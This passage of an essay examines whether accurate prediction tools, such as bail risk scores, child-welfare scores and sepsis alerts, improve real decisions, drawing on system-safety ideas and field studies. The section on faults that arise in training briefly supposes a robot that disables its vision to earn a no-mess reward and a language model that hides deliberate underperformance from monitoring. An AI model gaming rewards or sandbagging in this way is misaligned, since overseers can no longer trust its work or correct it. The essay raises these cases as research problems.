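6. **Look for causes and change the design.** Perhaps the programmers made the alert page only once, to spare nurses from constant alarms, while the nurses assume that an urgent alert will repeat. The software works as specified and the nurses behave sensibly, but a patient could die. The hospital could have the alert page a doctor if no nurse responds within ten minutes.
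7. **Keep checking.** Another of Leveson's lessons is that systems drift towards higher risk. If the alert seems to work, managers may cut the night staff, much as Uber dropped its second operator after giving the first a simpler tablet to use. The hospital therefore needs audits, investigations of near misses, and a way for nurses to report problems without fear of punishment.

A developer who ran the software on old records could find the patients it missed and many of the late pages. But the misunderstanding about repeated alerts wouldn't show up, because no nurse was responding to the software when the hospital collected the records.

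This method also helps decide how much of the surrounding system to include, a question Selbst and colleagues left open. Dobbe, following Leveson, recommends including the conditions for an accident that designers have some control over and making institutions responsible for the rest. The hospital can control who gets paged, for example, but not how sick its patients are. Dobbe's recommendation leaves some room for argument, since a company with more money and influence controls more, but it is more specific than the advice to include at least one social element.

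Dobbe warns that AI's flexibility makes these methods hard to apply, and there is also no good test of how much they help. Kroll and colleagues say that people knew about the risks behind major disasters beforehand but failed to act. However, many organisations probably ignore warnings without having a disaster, and investigators seldom write long reports about them. Accident reports therefore can't show how many deaths a better safety culture would prevent, even when they show how a company's failings contributed to a death. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare accident rates in similar organisations with and without these practices.

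### Three fields and their frames

Andrus and colleagues compared three fields that each try to bring people into the technical picture. *Human-in-the-loop autonomy* is their name for research on robots and other machines that have to work around people. They argue that each field inherited its boundaries from the kind of harm it feared most:

| Field | Main fear | What researchers usually model | What they tend to leave out |
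|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Extinction | A very capable AI system and the people whose goals it should share | The history and politics of the institutions that use AI |
| Fair machine learning | Inequality | A model's results for different groups | Differences between institutions, such as a bank and a criminal court |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | Physical accidents | A machine and the people near it | Effects on society as a whole |

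These choices affect what counts as a solution. Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy might have a self-driving car predict what nearby drivers will do before it changes lanes, and give it a safe fallback in case they do something else. This approach suits the Tempe crash, because the pedestrian did something the software wasn't designed to handle and the car had no adequate fallback. But a researcher who modelled only the car and the pedestrian would leave out Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

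Andrus and colleagues find fair machine learning the most open to outside criticism, including the argument that police shouldn't use facial recognition at all. But their description of AI safety is too narrow to cover the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which deliberately set extreme scenarios aside and discussed practical faults in current methods. That paper's frame was narrow because it centred on the machine, and it didn't depend on a fear of extinction.

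### Faults that arise in training

Kroll and colleagues say that much AI safety research confuses safety with making models work better, and that it shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. This goes too far, because some faults can arise in training, regardless of which institution later uses the system. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, disabling its vision earns that reward however well the hospital is run. Managers could notice the dirty floors and switch the robot off, but somebody would still have to fix the reward.

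Other faults might be harder to see than dirty floors. Suppose training left a language model with a tendency to do worse work on some tasks than it could, without disclosing it. If the company's monitoring missed this, a safeguard around the model would have failed as well.

Faults of this kind are hard for system safety too, because one of Dobbe's four conditions is that whoever is in control can tell what is happening. Uber already had videos it could have watched to learn that its operators were distracted. When a model's poor work looks like an honest attempt, a company may have no such recording to check. It needs technical research to find the fault and managers who will act on the findings.

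## What judges and caseworkers do with risk scores

A developer can measure how often a risk score is right and whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. Those figures describe what a court does only if judges follow the score, or if their departures from it cancel out. The 2018 bail simulation assumed that judges would comply. Other researchers have studied how judges, hotline workers and lawyers use real tools. In almost every place they studied, people departed from the tool's advice so often that nobody could have worked out their decisions from the software alone.

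### Kentucky before and after 2011

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* lists the bands as 0 to 5 for low risk, 6 to 13 for moderate and 14 or more for high. In June 2011, House Bill 463 required judges to consider the score. It also recommended against money bail for defendants in the low or moderate band, though judges could still set it.

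The law raised the share of people released without having to post bail by 13 percentage points within months, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a summary of a brief by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compares the result with full compliance. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, to 100%. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. This is less than 13 points presumably because the release rate also counts people who paid bail, and some defendants whom the law spared from bail would have paid it. Anyone who assumed full compliance would have overstated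 the law's effect on release about ninefold.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how judges responded when the law added a recommendation to a risk level they could already see. The state calculated the risk level the same way before and after the change in June 2011. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, where the recommendation was new, with high-risk cases, where nothing similar had changed. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

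Part of that rise could have come from judges who had never looked at the scores until the law required it. Albright estimated that judges were already using scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though a score gives a judge no new information about them.

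Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but can't show what judges were thinking. Albright also cites similar evidence from research on sentencing guidelines. When officials miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges' sentences shifted in the same direction.

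The large effect that Albright found is compatible with the small one in the brief, because Albright's data end in 2013 and the effect kept fading afterward. Judges' decisions changed a great deal and then partly changed back, but a test of the model alone would not have detected this, because the score was as accurate in July 2011 as in May. It also would not have shown that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

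### New Jersey's fall in detention

New Jersey is the usual example of a risk score that worked. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since the state's reform. The state's courts reported a smaller fall, of about 44%, in the number of people in jail awaiting trial between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. That period starts a year before the reform took effect in January 2017.

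The score was also only one part of that reform. The same law nearly ended money bail, set deadlines for bringing cases to trial and let judges detain dangerous defendants outright. The police also began issuing more summonses instead of making arrests that lead to jail, a decision made before any judge sees a score. MDRC, a research organisation, evaluated the reform in 2019 and measured these changes together. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from the effect of the reform movements that introduce them.

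New Jersey jailed far fewer people while using a risk score, but that doesn't show that the score was the reason. In Kentucky, the law left money bail in place and judges gradually went back to using it, which is some reason to suspect that New Jersey's other changes caused much of the drop.

### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of a risk score. The best-studied one took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning the ratings into a recommendation.

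In Dane County a single judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases and not in odd-numbered ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Several of the same researchers ran a similar trial in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases from it. Since the software calculated a recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge saw it, the researchers could count how often the two agreed. Adding up their figures gives this:

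| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge releases without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and tool agree | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

In both Dane County and Utah, the tool recommended releasing about two-thirds of defendants without cash bail (first row). The Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool, while Utah's judges were much harsher. In cases where the tool recommended release, Utah's judges asked for cash about 80% of the time when they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% of the time when they could.

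Showing the score increased agreement by about 6 points in both places. In Utah more people were released as a result, but in Dane County the number barely changed because the judge became stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. A county couldn't have predicted how the PSA would affect its jail from the software or from another county's trial.

The local formulas and the courts both differ. Utah's judges decided alone, from a paper file with the arresting officer's account, and no lawyer spoke for the defendant. The Dane County judge decided at a hearing. A narrow frame leaves out facts like these, any of which might explain part of the gap.

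### How a trial can change the judge

The Dane County design assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect what the judge does in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is unlikely. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score in only half of cases may settle into a routine of deciding without it. If the court then used the tool in every case, the same judge might give it more attention.

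They describe a judge's *responsiveness*, J, as the chance of following the tool when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. In their simplest model,

J = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

where b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the tool and a is how much habit adds. Suppose that full obedience would raise the share of defendants detained by 10 points, and that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4 (the numbers are invented). In a trial that shows the score in half of cases, J is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the trial finds a rise of 4 points. Once every case comes with a score, J is 0.6 and the rise is 6 points. The trial would have understated the tool's effect by a third.

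The trial could also overstate the effect of the scores. In a second model, judges can cope with only so many warnings, and each "high risk" label they see makes them less likely to act on the next one. A trial that shows half of the scores also shows half of the warnings, so judges stay more responsive than they would in normal use. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, similar to alert fatigue among hospital staff. This model fits bail less well, because a judge who jails somebody never learns whether the warning was wrong.

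The software's cut-off and accuracy therefore affect the result both through the advice it gives and through how seriously people take that advice. A lower cut-off produces more warnings and, if the second model is right, leads the judge to give them less weight. This is a problem for any plan to test the software first and study the people later.

The original Dane County researchers looked for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the check couldn't have found the kind they describe, which in their model depends on the overall share of cases with scores. The check shuffled the order of the cases but left that share the same.

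To see how large the problem could be, Raji and Liu reused the Dane County data to simulate courts with two or three judges who behave in these ways. Changing how the scores were spread among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. But the judges were simulated, and Raji and Liu took the three habits from psychology and studies of other professions without measuring whether any real judge has them. Kentucky's fading effect suggests that responsiveness can change over the years, but it can't show why.

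Their remedy is to randomise by judge as well as by case, so that some judges always see a score and others never do. Dane County had only one judge, and this design needs many, since two groups of three or four could easily differ by chance.

### Sentencing judges with other aims

Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines as a way to keep people out of prison. The score identifies drug and property offenders who could safely get a punishment other than prison. According to *Judging Risk*, 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low risk.

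*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but it found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The pattern of the judges' departures from the recommendations suggested that they had aims besides preventing crime. The paper's 2019 version identifies one of these aims. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, but the score counts it against a defendant because young people reoffend more.

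An analyst who counted only reoffending would record each of those merciful sentences as a mistake, which is the omitted payoff bias that the New York bail researchers worried about. The judges' other aims also limit what a better predictor could have achieved. If judges won't count youth against a defendant, even though it is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, making the software more accurate about young people won't change many sentences.

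Virginia also uses a risk score for sex offenders, which can only raise the recommended sentence. A high score increases the top of the recommended range by up to 300%. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac) found that after the state introduced the score, sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as expected, but sentences for rape unexpectedly fell.

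In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large criminal courts said they used scores selectively at pretrial hearings. They tended to cite a score when it helped them justify a punitive decision, for example when they had too many cases or feared public criticism. Their accounts suggest that judges use scores partly to defend decisions they would have made anyway. The judges in Albright's study also used the tool to defend their decisions, but those decisions were lenient. Whether judges use a score to support harsher or more lenient decisions seems to depend on which choice the official advice makes easier to defend.

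Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's risk assessment tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of these judges, criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that officials rely uncritically on such tools. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the judges' most common complaint was that the tool wasn't helpful. This was partly because activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission not to show judges the risk scores directly. Instead, the tool only encouraged judges to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants, and none of those interviewed wanted to order more reports than before.

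### Tools that people didn't use

The clearest case of a tool going largely unused comes from lawyers. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to receive, which might help in judging a plea offer. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a quiz the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentencing.

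Abrams and colleagues interviewed the lawyers to find out why. Many had settled ways of working and doubted that the software would be worth the trouble of changing them. Some distrusted a program that didn't have all the information they had about a client, even though its predictions were better than their own. Others had ethical worries about how the researchers designed it.

As with the invented hospital alert, the benefit depended on how often people acted on the software's output. Here they almost never did, and no improvement in accuracy could have made up for that. The software may have provided information the lawyers weren't looking for. A separate interview study, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), found that public defenders saw the most promise in AI that could transcribe and summarise large amounts of evidence. They named cost, confidentiality, office rules and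 the poor quality of existing tools as obstacles.

Tools that recommend interventions instead of scoring risk can also go unused, and predicting the right quantity doesn't help if caseworkers have no reason to act on it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly selected which employment caseworkers got a tool that suggested a programme for each jobseeker. The tool chose the programme with the largest estimated benefit for that person, as critics of risk scores recommend, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

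### Whether the overrides are mistakes

Critics of model-level testing are right that when judges depart from the scores this much, a court can't assume that the software's test results describe its own decisions. But someone who thinks poorly of human judgement could accept all of this evidence and conclude that judges should stop overriding the software.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the Dane County judge decided better with the PSA than without it. They counted two kinds of error, asking for cash bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it, and releasing somebody who went on to offend or miss court. The first kind is impossible to observe directly, for the selective-labels reason given earlier. Randomisation gets around this. Write D = 1 for cash bail and D = 0 for release without it, and Y(0) for what the defendant would do if released, with 1 for misconduct.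 Then

error rate = P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) + P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1)

The first term equals P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0), so

error rate = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0) + P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1)

Nobody knows P(Y(0) = 0), the share of all defendants who would behave well. But which cases came with a score was random, so this share should be the same in both groups, and it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms involve only defendants the judge released, and the court has records of what they did.

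The PSA made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible values for how it would have compared with the judge. Even so, the tool's recommendations would have produced significantly more errors than the judge's decisions for missed court dates and for violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model in the judge's place would also have done worse.

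Angelova and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

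Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they held constant. The Dane County tool wanted cash bail from about 36% of defendants and the judge from about 25%. Most people behave well if released, so a stricter rule tends to make more errors by this count, even if it ranks people better. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss court:

| | Asked for cash | Of those, would miss court | Total errors |
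|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 9 | 27 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 14 | 28 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 11 | 23 |

These invented numbers show how the tool can do worse than the judge when its recommendations are followed, but better when it must require cash bail from the same number of people. The researchers in Dane County made the first comparison, and Angelova and colleagues made the second. The first is more relevant to a court considering handing decisions to the tool as it stands, while the second is a better test of whether the judge or the tool is better at telling defendants apart. The one judge in the Dane County comparison may also have been unusually good.

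The 90% figure is partly an estimate, because the researchers had to infer what detained defendants would have done if released, by extending the pattern across stricter and more lenient judges who saw similar cases. Without that inference, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone detained. More cautious versions of the inference gave similar results, so the finding is probably right in direction, though the exact percentage is less certain.

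The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

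Requiring judges to follow the tool would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make a few judges' decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides is right for every judge. A court would have to find out which judges' decisions would improve, and it can't do that by examining the software.

### Overrides on a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

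For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The workers did respond to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it meant asking a supervisor. They did this without being able to see the correct score. Their overrides caught errors that a fully automatic system would have acted on.

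*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. An audit of the tool alone would therefore have found a disparity more than twice as large as the one in the county's actual decisions. The smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result, because it doesn't show whether the workers investigated the right children.

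*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomized whether workers saw a risk score. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers could see the score, a better result than any of the court studies found.

One likely reason for the difference is that hotline workers have more information beyond the tool's inputs than the bail judges did. A hotline worker has heard the caller describe what is happening to the child, while the Allegheny tool uses only the records. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, from a report that consisted largely of the tool's inputs. With so little extra information, their overrides were less likely to be right. But extra information can't be the whole explanation, because the best tenth of those judges read the same reports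 as the rest.

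## Whether accurate predictions lead to better outcomes

Showing child protection workers a risk score led to fewer injuries among children, but showing one to a judge in Wisconsin made no clear difference to the judge's error rate. Neither study can show how much the score's accuracy mattered, because each tested only one tool. Hospitals offer a better comparison because they have installed several different alerts for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three people who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

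### An alert that learned from doctors' suspicions

Raji and colleagues use the sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a company that supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, as an example of a tool that scored well and then disappointed. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Their counts give a fuller picture than the well-known figure of 67% of cases missed:

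| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The tool issued alerts for 18% of patients and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of cases, so the tool was better than chance, but not by much. Doctors were already treating 660 of the sepsis patients it caught on time, so the alerts mattered most for the rest, whose treatment was late. Staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one of these late-treated patients.

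Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to find sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given that definition.

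Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a later study that shows the same fault. The tool scored 87% on all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. (These appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.)

Epic's sepsis alert is therefore a poor example of an accurate model that failed to help, because it wasn't accurate when a warning would have been useful. Researchers exposed the problem by testing the model on its own, using old records and a better definition of sepsis. People who favour this kind of test can fairly count it as a success, although it came after hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool.

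A model can also lose accuracy when the equipment used with it changes. Mirugwe describes software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India, where its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, fell as low as 14%. One reason was that the clinics used cameras that work without pupil-widening drops, which produced worse pictures.

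If a clinic with that lowest specificity screened 1,000 people, 900 of them healthy, it would refer 774 of the healthy people to an eye specialist. These referrals would take up specialists' time, although companies promote such tools as an answer to a shortage of specialists.

### The same alert in a Cleveland emergency department

Epic's alert has also done well in a randomised trial. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on 598 patients who came to the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, between August and December 2019. All of them got ordinary care, and some also had a flag in their electronic record and a message sent to the department's pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the tool as Epic's, and the trial's date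 means it was the first version, which did badly in Michigan.

The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The median patient spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital with the alert, compared with 22.5 without it. Staff didn't give more antibiotics overall, so they weren't getting faster just by treating everybody. Tarabichi, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, said other studies had assessed the score "in isolation", whereas he saw its role as supporting the team that treats sepsis.

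Several things might explain why the tool helped in Cleveland. Patients arrive in an emergency department before anyone has examined them, so a warning there is more likely to tell staff something new. Much of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist, who might have done as well with a cruder rule for choosing which patients to check. The tool may also have predicted better in Cleveland. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, one of which was MetroHealth. The trial was small and limited to one department, so it is modest evidence that a mediocre predictor can help when someone is assigned to act on it.

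Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. They set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. To catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

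A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how testers count its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for this version of the sepsis model when each hospital stay is counted once. When every prediction is counted separately, the AUC is 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Better engineering corrected much of the first version's inaccuracy, so Mirugwe's claim that the gap between accuracy and benefit "is not an engineering problem awaiting a better model" is too strong for this case. But Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure whether patients did better, so it can't show that patients benefited from the improvement. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

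### Alerts and the staff who answer them

Some hospitals planned how to respond to an alert while they were developing it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists at Duke University Hospital designed a workflow for a system called Sepsis Watch while others were still developing its model. The system notifies the hospital's rapid-response team when a patient shows early signs of sepsis, according to Duke Health.

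There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch helps patients, despite its good reputation. Liu and colleagues credit it with increasing treatment. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* says that it improved compliance with treatment standards, but the supporting percentages come from before its launch. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, knew of no published results on patient outcomes with Sepsis Watch.

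Studies of predictive systems often don't test whether the predictions improve outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of these systems in emergency care, includes 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which measured results in practice.

Boussina and colleagues measured the results of their own alert, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in San Diego. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, an alert from Johns Hopkins University, at several hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital, and NEJM Journal Watch describes a much larger one in Saudi Arabia, on 45 wards with 60,000 patients.

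| Alert | Who responded | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | A nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor | Deaths expected from earlier records | 9.5% of sepsis patients died, against 11.4% expected |
| TREWS | Clinicians, who recorded their own assessment | Patients whose alerts nobody acted on within three hours | Death rate 3.3 percentage points lower |
| Thai hospital | Emergency staff | A randomised control group | 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% |
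| Saudi wards | The patient's nurse and doctor, after training | Wards that had not yet started, in random order | Fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days |

The COMPOSER result would mean that 22 more patients survived over five months, but it depends heavily on an estimate of how many would have died without the alert. The observed death rate fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from a statistical model, which calculated that deaths would have risen without the alert. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall, and the researchers didn't check whether the alert led to unnecessary treatment of patients without sepsis.

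Staff took COMPOSER's alerts seriously. Each nurse got fewer than two a month, and nurses closed only about 6% of them without giving a response. By contrast, Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic tool's alerts in 2023. COMPOSER's developers designed it to make no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data, which greatly reduced false alarms. Fewer false alarms may have kept nurses willing to respond, so the effects of better prediction and better response are hard to separate.

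The TREWS comparison is between patients who got a fast response and patients who didn't. Staff might respond fastest to the patients whose illness is most obvious, or slowest when a ward is overcrowded, and either would affect the death rate regardless of the alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, at clinicians' request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. This change would have lowered the system's score on a model-level test that rewarded early warnings. In use, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

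The Thai alert had an AUC of 0.93, as high as any in this group, but it cut the median wait for antibiotics by only 4 minutes, from 50 to 46. The less accurate tool in Cleveland cut the wait by about 42 minutes. The Thai hospital already gave antibiotics quickly, so even a perfect alert could not have saved much time.

The Saudi wards used the crudest predictor, a checklist called qSOFA that triggers an alert if two of three signs (breathing, blood pressure and alertness) are abnormal. The Thai researchers found their own model significantly more accurate than qSOFA. Yet the Saudi trial, reported in Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), is the only randomised one in the table that found fewer deaths. It was also by far the largest, which made a difference easier to detect.

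Accuracy may still matter, since the Saudi wards might have saved more lives with a better predictor and the same training. To measure its effect, a hospital would have to give some wards a more accurate alert than others and keep the response to alerts the same, which none of these studies did.

### Dropout warnings and advising

Schools and universities use similar tools to find students who may drop out. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which found that a data-guided advising programme called MAAPS raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They contrast this with an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System for schools, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success.

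Georgia State may have succeeded because it offered advice as well as a warning. That explanation fits the sepsis evidence, but the comparison can't establish it, because the students were of different ages and the Wisconsin researchers couldn't assign the tool at random. The 7 points are also the effect of the whole advising programme, so they don't show what the predictions contributed.

A university could separate the effect of the predictions from that of the extra advising by adding a third group. In an invented example, 50% of students graduate with ordinary advising, 57% with extra advising guided by predictions, and 55% with the same amount of extra advising but no predictions. The extra advising would then account for 5 of the 7 points and the predictions for 2. If the third group also reached 57%, the university could keep the extra advising without the predictions. A test of the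 predictor's accuracy would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Models that look better because patients did worse

In the sepsis and dropout cases, an accurate model at worst made no difference. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can also do harm that improves its AUC.

In one example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will live for another six months, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the therapy from the people it was helping. They now die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions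 about them look more accurate.

The general result uses the potential outcomes from earlier, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, where a value of 1 means survival. X divides patients into two groups. The proof assumes that:

- the hospital used to treat everyone or no one
- it now treats only the group whose predicted survival is above a cut-off
- the mix of patients stays the same, and each group includes both survivors and deaths

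If treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, so that P(Y(1) = 1 | X) ≥ P(Y(0) = 1 | X), the AUC can't fall after the change. Now suppose that the hospital used to treat everyone. The change harms the group that loses treatment if

P(Y(1) = 1 | X) > P(Y(0) = 1 | X)

for that group, or in other words if the treatment was working. Both conditions can easily hold at once. How accurate the model was on old records doesn't appear in either of them, so a better model gives no protection.

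Here are some invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group. The second row shows the harmful case. The third shows a hospital that instead uses the same predictions to give the patients with the worse outlook an extra treatment that nobody got before.

| | Survive, good outlook | Survive, poor outlook | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Treatment withdrawn from the poor-outlook group | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |
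| Extra treatment given to the poor-outlook group | 60 | 55 | 0.53 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is easy to work out:

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of survivors with a good outlook − share of deaths with a good outlook)

Before the model, 60 of the 90 survivors and 40 of the 110 patients who died had a good outlook, which gives an AUC of ½ × (1 + 0.67 − 0.36) = 0.65. After the hospital withdraws treatment, 60 of the 70 survivors and 40 of the 130 patients who died had a good outlook. Twenty more people have died, but the AUC rises to 0.77 because the model separates the two groups better. In the third row, 25 more people survive, but the model looks barely better than guessing, so an auditor who judged it by its AUC would recommend switching it off.

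Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like those from Michigan could be interpreted differently, because an alert that helps patients can become less accurate by doing so. The faulty definition of sepsis seems a more likely explanation for the low accuracy of Epic's first version.

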